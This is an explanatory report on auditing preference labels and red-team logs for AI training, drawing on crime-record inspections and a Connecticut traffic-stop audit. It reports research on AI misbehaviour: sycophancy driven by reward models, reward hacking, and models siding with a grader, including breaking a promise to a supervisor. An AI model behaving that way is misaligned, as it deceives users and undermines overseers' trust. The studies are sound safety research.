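Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied errors that favour a particular kind of response. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question, exaggerating the feature while leaving the rest alone. On average, the choices of reward models and AI judges conflicted with the majority of three human judgements in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness.

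The researchers then looked at 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. Where only one response had a list-like structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points for a list. If a reward model has learned to add that bonus, the list wins every comparison in which nothing else differs.

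Favouring lists may not be a mistake, since people mostly preferred the structured versions too. Jargon is a better example of a mistake. Raters had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time, a preference so slight that few quality checks would catch it, yet the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the jargon tests. Further training on examples in which the exaggerated version loses reduced the average rate of disagreement to 32.5%, but most of the problem remained.

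Methods designed for noisy labels can also fail when the errors favour one kind of response. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared labels flipped at random with labels flipped based on response length, which made shorter responses look better. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. When at least 20% of labels were flipped based on length, a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels did worse than plain DPO.

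### How a lean becomes flattery

Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is wrong. They show mathematically that training makes sycophancy worse when responses that agree with the user earn higher scores than responses that correct the user. Comparing average scores is enough to predict this effect under weak training, but under strong training a few agreeing responses with very high scores can decide the outcome.

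This gap comes from labels on comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Its size depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, so counting how often that response wins isn't enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine of ten such comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is about -0.09, so correction gets the higher average score.

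To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. As the researchers generated more ordinary responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

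This is good evidence that a reward model's bias predicts which way behaviour will move, but weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because the experiment started from finished reward models. The researchers suspect that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. A developer could test this by having someone other than the prompt's writer judge half of the comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect training to amplify any bias from raters' working conditions in a similar way.

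### What's In My Human Feedback?

All of these studies chose in advance which feature to examine. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself:

1. Software turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct that difference from a few of 32 possible features, about four per comparison. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to capture a recurring difference, such as the use of emojis.
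3. A language model reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart. A second model applies the description to 300 other comparisons, and the researchers keep it only if the results match.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured 67% of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. They also matched raters' written reasons in 60% of the comparisons checked, against 33% for features picked at random. Here are some of the results for five of the datasets:

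| Dataset | Feature and change in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7%); engaging with a violent or illegal request (-14%) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9%); declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (-14%) |
| LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text (+19%); refusing the request (-31%) |
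| Community Alignment, the five-country set described earlier | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset (+17%); emphasis on sustainability (-34%) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10%); slang and informal language (+7%) |

Some preferences were reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, which could cancel out a preference or change a model in ways they don't expect.

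The method can't show why the datasets differ, because each had its own participants, prompts and responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but PRISM collected responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four diverse answers. PRISM's features are therefore mostly about style and refusal, and Community Alignment's are more about content.

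The sustainability result shows how a reward model can learn the wrong preference from reasonable labels. The examples suggest that Community Alignment's raters rejected responses that mentioned sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

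Movva and colleagues tried to correct LMArena's data by reversing up to 1,000 labels on comparisons in which one response most clearly refused and the other usually gave unsafe content. A reward model trained on the original votes chose correctly on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the corrected labels raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Random errors would have pulled the original score towards 25%, so a score far below that suggests the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

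Whether the original votes were errors depends on their purpose. They may accurately record what LMArena's users wanted. In Coyne's terms, relabelling them corrected the data if the raters were standing in for a developer that wants refusals, but falsified it if the votes were evidence of users' preferences.

### Cleaning the labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The most consistent method was to remove any label that more than half of six public reward models disagreed with. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, as measured by a separate reward model. Reversing those labels instead of removing them lowered the score to 3.2, and reversal also did worse than no cleaning on two of the other three datasets.

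This is consistent with the success of reversing votes on LMArena. Movva and colleagues had identified a specific pattern and read examples of it, whereas Yeh and Li's committee flagged labels for many different reasons. When Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found that many had poor prompts, such as just a greeting or a vague question. Neither label would be much use for such prompts, and some of the flagged labels were right.

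Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check the cleaning against. They used reward models both to clean the data and to score the outcome, so cleaning could strengthen a bias that these models share, such as one towards long answers, and the scores could count it as an improvement. They recommend removing roughly 20% to 30% of the data, but on UltraFeedback one of their methods lowered the average score at every removal rate they tried.

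### When training tolerates errors

Some of the strongest evidence that training tolerates wrong labels comes from verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the checking of answers. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 - share of wrong answers approved - share of right answers rejected.

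The same thing happened in the first example of this section, where flipping 10% of labels each way cut A's lead from 60 points to 48, a factor of 0.8. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of the answers in the marking key were wrong.

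This tolerance has limits even for random errors. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

Labelling errors are much more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, training with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, an AI judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Errors tied to particular questions, which the model could not trigger at will, did less harm.

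Gupta and Joshi's review mostly leaves out preference labels, but their distinction probably applies to these labels too. A language model can easily write long answers, lists and flattery, so a bias in the labels towards any of these resembles the "python" flaw more than a random flip.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might also learn to infer what its grader wants and put that ahead of what users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other set swapped these preferences. If each copy adopts the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is putting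 the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

They did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after training on documents with these preferences reversed. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

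The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a reward model trained on raters' choices. But if preference training has the same effect, a model could recognise that a user needs correcting and still agree with them, because agreement scores well.

### What AI raters inherit

AI raters that replace people still depend on the human record, because developers use it to instruct, train and check them. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions as its human raters and added a sentence encouraging caution, because the model had approved too much. The added sentence raised the model's kappa with the majority human vote from 0.40 to 0.48. Any ambiguity in the human guidelines was also in the AI's instructions, and the kappa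 comparison left out minority votes.

Other methods copy human practice more directly. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) fits AI judges to how people have actually labelled, and describes agreement with human judgements as a central requirement. Judges fitted this way may learn useful unwritten rules, but also habits that annotators formed under a deadline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human evaluations inherit people's biases and inconsistencies.

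Checking an AI rater against human labels can reward it for repeating the human raters' mistakes. Suppose hurried raters wrongly chose the longer answer in 40 of 100 comparisons. An AI that is always right will agree with them on 60, while one that copies their mistakes will agree on all 100. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point that matching non-attitudes, the answers of people who had no opinion, shows nothing. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recommends correcting AI judges toward human preferences if the goal is to match people, but accepts that human bias may cause some of the differences.

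AI judges add faults of their own. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for long answers, for answers in a certain position, and for text the judge itself would be likely to write. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Wu found that when a user disagreed with an AI judge's choice, the median model gave way in 91% of trials.

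Using several AI judges helps less than using the same number of independent judges would, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges would be right 98% of the time, but two independent judges with ties broken at random would still be right only 80% of the time.

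An AI rater may even pass on traits that have no visible connection to the responses it rates. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could transmit behavioural traits to a neutral model through preference labels alone, although each label records only which of two responses the judge preferred. Someone checking these labels one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

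## Checking a sample of records against the source

The most direct way to audit a record is to go back to the event it describes and decide again what the entry should say. Inspectors of the police in England and Wales have checked crime records this way in every force since 2014, partly by listening to the public's phone calls. Unlike a measure of agreement, this method estimates how often records are correct under the rules for making them.

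### How the inspectors do it

HMIC ran the first of these national inspections. It became HMICFRS in 2017, when it took on fire and rescue services, and completed 55 further inspections and follow-up reviews by 2020, according to HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity programme (crime recording inspections)*. The method set out in HMICFRS's *Victim service assessment* (2021) has six main steps:

1. The police force hands over its incident records for a three-month period that ended a month before the inspection. Staff create an incident record when somebody contacts the police, whether or not it leads to a crime record.
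2. Inspectors pick out the incidents likely to contain a crime, using the "opening code" that staff chose at the start.
3. They draw random samples of violent offences, sexual offences and all other crime except fraud.
4. They listen to the calls, read the notes and decide which crimes the force should have recorded under the counting rules.
5. They compare this with the crimes the force did record.
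6. They weight the three results to match each group's share of the force's crime.

Opening codes matter because staff can close an incident under the wrong code. HMIC gives the example of a burglary that staff open as a burglary but wrongly close as a "suspicious incident". If inspectors chose incidents by their closing codes, they would miss this one.

The number of crimes to check comes from a standard formula:

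n = 1.96² × p × (1 - p) / m²

Here p is the expected recording accuracy and m is the acceptable margin of error. If inspectors expect 90% accuracy, they need a sample of about 138 crimes for a margin of 5 percentage points, or about 384 for a margin of 3 points. HMICFRS aims for a margin of 5 points for each group of offences and 3 points for all crime in a force.

The results appear in HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025:

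| Share of reported crimes that police recorded | 2014 | 2016–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 80.5% | 89.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The counting rules changed in 2023, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. But HMICFRS attributes much of the rise to better recording.

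HMICFRS's published results for individual forces ranged from 86.4% to 98.1% between 2021 and 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists lower results for three forces in the same period: Devon and Cornwall (84.0%), Sussex (85.6%) and Gloucestershire (86.0%). HMICFRS had graded all three "inadequate" and later re-audited every force with that grade, so its range probably uses their second results.

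### From a sample to a national estimate

Inspectors also found crimes that forces should not have recorded, such as accidental damage entered as criminal damage. These made up 379 of the 16,257 recorded crimes they checked, or 2.3%. HMICFRS combined the two error rates to estimate how many crimes were missing from the national figures for the year to March 2025:

- Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes. Removing 2.3% leaves about 5,187,000 that belonged in the record.
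- If these were 94.8% of the crimes that police should have recorded, the full number was 5,187,000 / 0.948, or about 5,472,000.
- The difference is about 285,000 unrecorded crimes.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out. About 122,000 entries should not have been there, so the published total was only about 162,000 too low, or 3%. A change of one percentage point in the accuracy figure would move the estimate by nearly 60,000 crimes.

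The 285,000 figure leaves out crimes that nobody reported, and the accuracy rate depends on which reporting routes inspectors checked. In 2014, about 8% of recorded crime reached the police by routes that HMIC could not include in its main sample, such as front desks and specialist units. A small separate check suggested that recording was worse for those routes.

The gap was bigger for incidents that police had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal", meaning behaviour aimed at a particular person or group. In 2014 HMIC did not examine antisocial behaviour in depth, because a rough estimate suggested that only about 3% of such incidents should have been recorded as crimes. Between 2021 and 2025, inspectors checked 2,242 incidents of the personal kind and found 777 crimes that police should have recorded, of which they had recorded 403 (51.9%).

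Half of the missing crimes were harassment. In one case, young people threw eggs at the house of a man with learning disabilities, who told police he was afraid to go out. Inspectors took the most recent incidents from each force instead of a random sample, so the percentage is less precise than the headline figures. But it shows that a force can do well in the main audit and still miss many crimes in a category that staff don't think of as crime.

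### The same steps for feedback data

The method carries over fairly directly if the developer has kept the material:

| Step | Preference labels | Red-team logs |
|---|---|---|
| Start from everything that came in | Every comparison that raters saw, including those they skipped and those a filter dropped | Every conversation, including those that testers did not submit |
| Go back to the source | The conversation, both responses in their original order, and the guidelines in force that day | The full transcript, the exact version of the system, and the definition of failure in force |
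| Judge again | Somebody who applies the same guidelines without seeing the label | Somebody who knows the subject and has not seen the recorded outcome |
| Compare | Count labels that break the guidelines | Count missed failures and false entries separately |

The second judge should assess each record without seeing the original label. In Wu's experiment, people defended choices they had never made, so an auditor who sees the label first may well find reasons to agree with it.

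Auditors also make mistakes, which can make a dataset look worse than it is. Suppose 92% of labels are right, and an auditor choosing between the same two responses is also right 92% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the auditor will agree with only 85% of the labels. The developer could have two auditors judge each comparison and a third settle their disagreements.

Who should judge the labels depends on which of Coyne's three models applies. The judge needs a third option besides "right" and "wrong" for comparisons where the guidelines allow either choice. Otherwise, auditors would count differences in taste as errors. If they put 150 of 500 labels in this third group and find 322 of the other 350 correct, recording accuracy is 92% among labels that had a right answer.

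If all 500 sampled labels have a right answer and 92% are correct, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons or 4 million. At 30 minutes per label, one auditor would need 250 hours to check the sample.

Comparing groups takes more labels. If the 500 labels cover ten languages equally, each language has only 50, and the margin of error for each is about 7.5 points. With 500 labels from each of two vendors, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.4 points, so the audit couldn't reliably distinguish a vendor at 92% from one at 94%.

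Two accuracy estimates can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap. The Office for Statistics Regulation treated a change in a police force's accuracy as statistically significant only if the margins did not overlap, so it called Dyfed-Powys's rise from 87.8% (±1.7) to 91.6% (±2.7) not significant. But the margin for the difference is the square root of 1.7² + 2.7², or about 3.2 points, and the rise of 3.8 points exceeds it. A developer using the overlap rule could miss a real decline in a vendor's work.

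The hard part of checking red-team logs is finding failures that testers missed. Suppose testers marked 500 of 10,000 conversations as failures. An auditor checks 200 of the 500 and confirms 180, which suggests about 450 are real. The auditor also checks 200 of the other 9,500 and finds 4 failures, which suggests testers missed about 190. Recording accuracy is then 450 / (450 + 190), or about 70%.

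This estimate is very uncertain. Finding 4 failures in 200 conversations is compatible with about 50 to 480 missed failures, and so with an accuracy of 48% to 90%. If the auditor checked 2,000 of these conversations and found 40 failures, the accuracy range would narrow to 64% to 77%. HMIC had a similar problem with robbery and sexual offences, each about 2% of recorded crime, so it sampled them at a higher rate and then weighted the results. An auditor could do the same for rare but serious kinds of failure.

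An audit should also distinguish missing entries from entries in the wrong category. Police should have recorded 1,892 incidents as rape between 2021 and 2025, but failed to record 132 of them that way. They made no entry for 42 of these, put 64 in a category for unconfirmed reports, and recorded 26 under another crime. Filing dangerous medical advice as a harmless factual slip would be a similar mistake in a red-team log, and a count of all failures would not reveal it.

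### Relabelling audits of public datasets

Researchers have re-examined public preference datasets in several ways, but these checks differ from a crime inspection in important respects.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) look for labels in HH-RLHF that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each comparison, their software finds 15 others with similar prompts. A language model then estimates how likely the recorded choice is, with and without one of these neighbours as an example. Labels with unusually large shifts in this estimate go to an AI judge, together with the neighbour that conflicts with them most.

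The AI judge confirmed errors in 191 of 450 pairs that software had flagged as suspicious in HH-RLHF's test set. This 42% error rate applies only to the flagged pairs, not to the whole dataset. If all 191 errors are real, at least 2% of the test set's 8,552 pairs are wrong, but the true share could be much higher. Whether a pair is wrong is also debatable, because Anthropic had largely let raters decide for themselves what was harmful.

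For HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues looked for top-scored responses that shared a flaw with similar responses scored near the bottom. The AI judge confirmed 18 of 70 flagged pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs drawn at random from those the software had not flagged. The confirmed cases included invented citations and wrong dates. The method therefore finds errors faster than random checking, which helps a developer repair its data, but only a random sample can show how many errors there are.

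In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked facts rather than preferences in 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF. They found that more than 40% of the chosen answers were inaccurate. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and because the sample came from a filtered part, the figure doesn't describe the whole dataset.

A preference label can be correct even when the chosen response is wrong because, as Lambert points out, that response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The same paper notes that raters for Meta's Llama 3.1 could write their own answer when they found the options unsatisfactory. An auditor can treat a rater-written answer as a sign that neither response was good enough.

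*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions. It reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries. Training on the changed labels raised models' win rate against a baseline model from 51.0% to 55.7% for HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% for TL;DR. This suggests that the reversals helped more than they hurt, but nobody judged the comparisons again, so the 25% and 20% can't be read as error rates.

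In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers classified the human values expressed in 6,501 HH-RLHF preferences. After several rounds of discussion and practice, they reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They did not check whether the preference labels were right, but the result suggests that trained auditors can apply shared definitions consistently.

### What public datasets keep

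In 2014 each force's list of incidents gave HMIC a reference number, a date, and the opening and closing codes. Public feedback datasets often keep less:

| Dataset | Rater identity | Date or time taken | Guideline version | Individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | No | No | No |
| HelpSteer2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, in a later release |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | No | No | No | Up to three; discarded votes missing |
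| MultiPref | Expert or crowdworker | Time taken | Unconfirmed | Four |
| PRISM | Links each score to a participant | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| PluriHarms | Links each score to a rater | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| 2022 red-team log | Anonymous number | No | No | Tester's own rating |

Ghafouri and colleagues could look for contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms because both datasets link scores to the people who gave them. They could not have done this with HH-RLHF, which has only a "chosen" and a "rejected" column. An auditor can still judge HH-RLHF's comparisons again, but can't tell whether the errors come from a few careless raters or from all of them.

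The missing guideline versions are a more basic problem, though developers may have kept private copies. Lambert notes that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they buy, so outside auditors may need the vendor's permission as well as the developer's.

### Inspectors have discretion too

Inspectors' verdicts also depend on rules and judgement. HMICFRS and each force decide together which opening codes are likely to contain crimes, so the force has some influence over which records inspectors see.

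Inspectors can influence the rules as well. In one case, a woman told paramedics that she had been raped but refused to speak to the police, who recorded it as an unconfirmed report. Inspectors counted this as an error because police should record a professional's report as a crime, a rule HMIC had recommended in 2014. The police entry was wrong under the current rules, but a different inspectorate might have recommended a different rule.

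Grading the results also requires choosing where to set the boundaries. According to HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity programme*, the inspectorate slightly lowered and widened the range of recording rates for each grade in 2017. A force near a boundary could therefore have received a better grade without improving its recording.

HMICFRS limits this discretion. Auditors take a course whose content the national crime registrar approves. A crime registrar or deputy from another force reviews the results, and the inspected force can challenge them. If the two sides can't agree, a senior HMICFRS officer decides. Raters seldom have a similar right of challenge, although it would help an audit of their labels too. A rater who had followed an unwritten answer about an edge case could explain that before the auditor counted the label as wrong.

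### Inspection changes behaviour, and results age

People may work differently when they know someone will check their work. For this reason, HMIC took its 2014 sample from a period before it announced the inspection. A developer could likewise wait until the vendor has delivered the batches before choosing which ones to audit.

Before its 2014 inspection, HMIC checked almost 3,000 incidents in eight police forces and found no unnecessary crime records, so it left over-recording out of the national audit. By 2021–25 the over-recording rate was 2.3%, and in some forces it reached 5%. Inspectors may have looked more carefully the second time, but forces had also had longer to adapt. They had a reason to record doubtful cases because, as the Office for Statistics Regulation points out, only under-recording counts against a force's grade. One force said it started "recording everything" after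 a poor result.

An audit of a red-team vendor should count false entries as well as missed failures. Otherwise the vendor can improve its score by logging every doubtful response as a failure.

A good inspection result may not last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections. Devon and Cornwall's rate fell from 93.4% in 2017 to 84.0%. HMICFRS reports that accuracy gradually declined after the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, stopped auditing crime records in 2004. Inspectors visit each force only every three to five years, and most forces have no other published measure of accuracy between visits.

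Some police forces also run their own audits. In *Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (P C C) response to inspections*, the chief constable reports that inspectors put the force's accuracy at 98.0% in 2024, with a margin of 1.6 percentage points. The force's own audits in 2025 found 98% compliance for violent crime and 95% for domestic abuse.

A finished dataset doesn't change, so an audit of it stays valid as long as the standard does. But a developer may trust a vendor's next batch only because the last one was good. Suppose 95% of labels are right in the first three weeks of a six-week contract and 85% in the last three. An audit of the first three weeks would find 95%, but the figure for the whole contract is 90% if both halves have the same number of labels. Checking some labels every week would reveal the decline early enough to act on it.

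### Who should do the checking

In 2014, HMIC recommended that force crime registrars report directly to the deputy chief constable and have access to the chief constable. Forces have also separated the people who record crime from those who monitor performance, and one force described a "sterile corridor" between them. The purpose is to stop anyone who benefits from a lower crime figure from deciding what counts as a crime.

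All nine forces that spoke to the Office for Statistics Regulation said that inspections were instrumental in improving their recording. They had reason to tell a regulator this, but the decline after 2004 and the rise after 2014 are consistent with what they said.

A vendor could have its own registrar, who reports to the head of the company and not to the manager responsible for delivering labels on time. The developer would need a similar separation, because a team waiting for training data for its next model has a reason to accept doubtful batches.

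Somebody also has to check that these arrangements work. After the 2014 parliamentary inquiry, the UK's statistics authorities produced a guide for organisations that publish statistics from other people's records. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015) covers four areas, which would translate into these questions for a developer:

- How do raters work, and what might influence their labels?
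- How does the developer communicate with the vendor?
- What checks does the vendor make?
- What checks does the developer make itself?

The toolkit has four levels of assurance, from A0 (none) to A3 (comprehensive). The *Universal Credit statistics quality assurance of administrative data report* explains that the choice of level depends on the risk of poor data and the public interest in the statistics. At A3, the Office for Statistics Regulation expects the publisher to investigate how suppliers check their data, identify the results of independent audits, and publish detailed documentation. Few public preference datasets would come close to this standard.

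The toolkit's weakness is that publishers decide for themselves which level they need. It also includes the warning "Don't trust the safeguards". Yet in 2024 the regulator found that the Home Office still knew little about how police forces checked their own data, and only asked them to confirm that their figures were accurate and suitable for publication. A developer that accepts a vendor's assurance about quality is in much the same position.

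In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published list of commitments doesn't mention feedback data.

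These auditors will also be in a weaker position than police inspectors. HMICFRS has a legal duty to inspect forces, whereas the companies will hire their own auditors under a voluntary agreement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In policing, registrars in other forces and the statistics regulator provide this check. For AI, a second firm could reassess part of the first firm's sample, provided the first firm had drawn the sample itself and kept the source material.

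## Comparing records with an independent source

Inspecting a sample is slow because somebody has to judge every case again. If two organisations kept separate records of the same events, an auditor can use software to compare all the entries in both, a method statisticians call record linkage. An audit of the Connecticut State Police shows what this method can find, and what happened to the officers the audit put under suspicion.

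### The Connecticut traffic stop audit

Police officers in Connecticut have to record the race and ethnicity of drivers they stop, and analysts use the resulting database to look for racial profiling. Traffic tickets also go to the state courts, so each ticket should leave one record in the profiling database and another in the court system.

The news site CT Mirror reports that four troopers had fabricated hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay rises, promotions and specialty vehicles. According to officials, no driver ever received a fake ticket, so the tickets existed only in police data. After newspapers exposed the case, analysts at the University of Connecticut checked whether the problem was more widespread. They searched court records for each of the 804,063 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted to a profiling database between 2014 and 2021. They called a record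 "overreported" if it was only in the profiling database and "underreported" if it was only in the court system.

The analysts found no match for 25,966 of the police records, or 3.2%, and thought the number of false records might exceed 58,000. These figures depend on the rule for deciding whether two entries describe the same ticket. A typing error leaves a real ticket unmatched if the rule requires every detail to agree, but a rule that is too loose can match an invented ticket to a real one from the same shift.

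*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the standard compromise, which gives each detail a number of points:

points for agreement = log₂(m / u)

Here m is how often the detail agrees when two entries describe the same event, and u is how often it agrees by chance. If badge numbers agree in 98% of true pairs and 0.1% of false ones, agreement adds about 10 points. Agreement on the driver's sex, which occurs in half of false pairs, adds only 1. Disagreement subtracts points in a similar way, so a pair with one wrong detail can still count as a match if enough other details agree. The auditor accepts pairs with high totals, rejects those with low ones and checks the rest by hand.

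Some unmatched records are normal for any trooper. The average trooper in the audit had 618 records, of which about 20 would be unmatched at the overall rate. The analysts identified 311 troopers with "significant discrepancies", then narrowed the list to the 130 whose discrepancies were most significant. With this many troopers in the audit, a test that wrongly flags 5% of people would flag about 65 even if they were all equally careful. Chance alone therefore can't explain a total of 311, but it might explain why some of those troopers were identified.

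Overreported tickets were more likely to list a white driver, and underreported ones were more likely to involve a Black or Hispanic driver. Both errors made white drivers' share of tickets look larger than it was. But the effect on statewide totals was small because few records were involved. Suppose 80% of unmatched records and 70% of the others list a white driver. Removing the unmatched records would lower the white share statewide by only 0.3 percentage points. In a barracks where 30% of records were unmatched, it would lower the share by 3 points.

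### What the mismatches turned out to mean

The state's governor appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how widespread the problem was and whether officers had acted deliberately. Her team relied on the state police's own attempt to reconcile the records. According to Newsday (2024), the police had cleared nearly 90 of the 130 troopers by the time her report came out in February 2024, and were still reviewing the records.

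Daly's team concluded that 74 of the 81 active troopers and constables it considered had probably not committed intentional misconduct. It referred the other seven to internal affairs. Newsday reports that there was no proof of misconduct by these seven, but that investigators could not explain why the officers had apparently reported more stops than they made. The team found no evidence that anyone had set out to distort the racial figures. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) explains that the team examined internal emails and interviewed officers. This gave the team evidence that it could not have obtained by comparing databases.

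Many of the errors had ordinary causes, such as dispatchers' mistakes and faulty printers or computer terminals. CT Mirror gives the example of Andrew Matthews, a former trooper who had become the police union's executive director. The profiling database lacked 224 tickets linked to his badge number. Matthews said he had driven an old car without electronic equipment, written many tickets by hand and passed the details to dispatchers, who may not have entered them.

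The union called the audit "rushed" and "sloppy". Ken Barone, one of its authors, replied that it had never tried to establish intent and that the new report confirmed its findings. In Connecticut Public's *Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings'*, Barone counts 110,000 unreliable records: 38,000 with more than seven errors each, 52,000 duplicates and 26,000 without a match. (These add up to 116,000, so some records may belong to more than one group.)

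Barone is right that an innocent error still makes a record unreliable. But according to CT Mirror, the audit called any record that did not reflect a real stop "falsified", which most people would hear as an accusation. In the follow-up, Daly's team did not investigate whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the database, although the missing records were more likely to involve Black and Hispanic drivers. In August 2024, CT Mirror reported that federal prosecutors had closed their own investigation without bringing charges.

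A mismatch means that at least one of the two records is unreliable or that somebody linked them wrongly, but it doesn't show why. After reviewing the data, the state police cleared about two-thirds of the 130 troopers on the list. A vendor that banned every rater flagged by a similar comparison could wrongly ban many of them.

### Feedback records that could be linked

Developers and vendors already keep several records that should describe the same work:

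| Records to link | What a mismatch might reveal | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's work log and delivered labels | Labels that nobody worked on | The software saved a label under the wrong account |
| Raters' original votes and the finished dataset | Votes that somebody removed | A documented filter dropped them |
| Red-team entries and the developer's stored model outputs | Edited transcripts, or failures that testers never submitted | The tester used a different version of the model |
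| Dates of guideline changes and dates of labels | Labels that follow an old rule | The rater had opened the task before the change |

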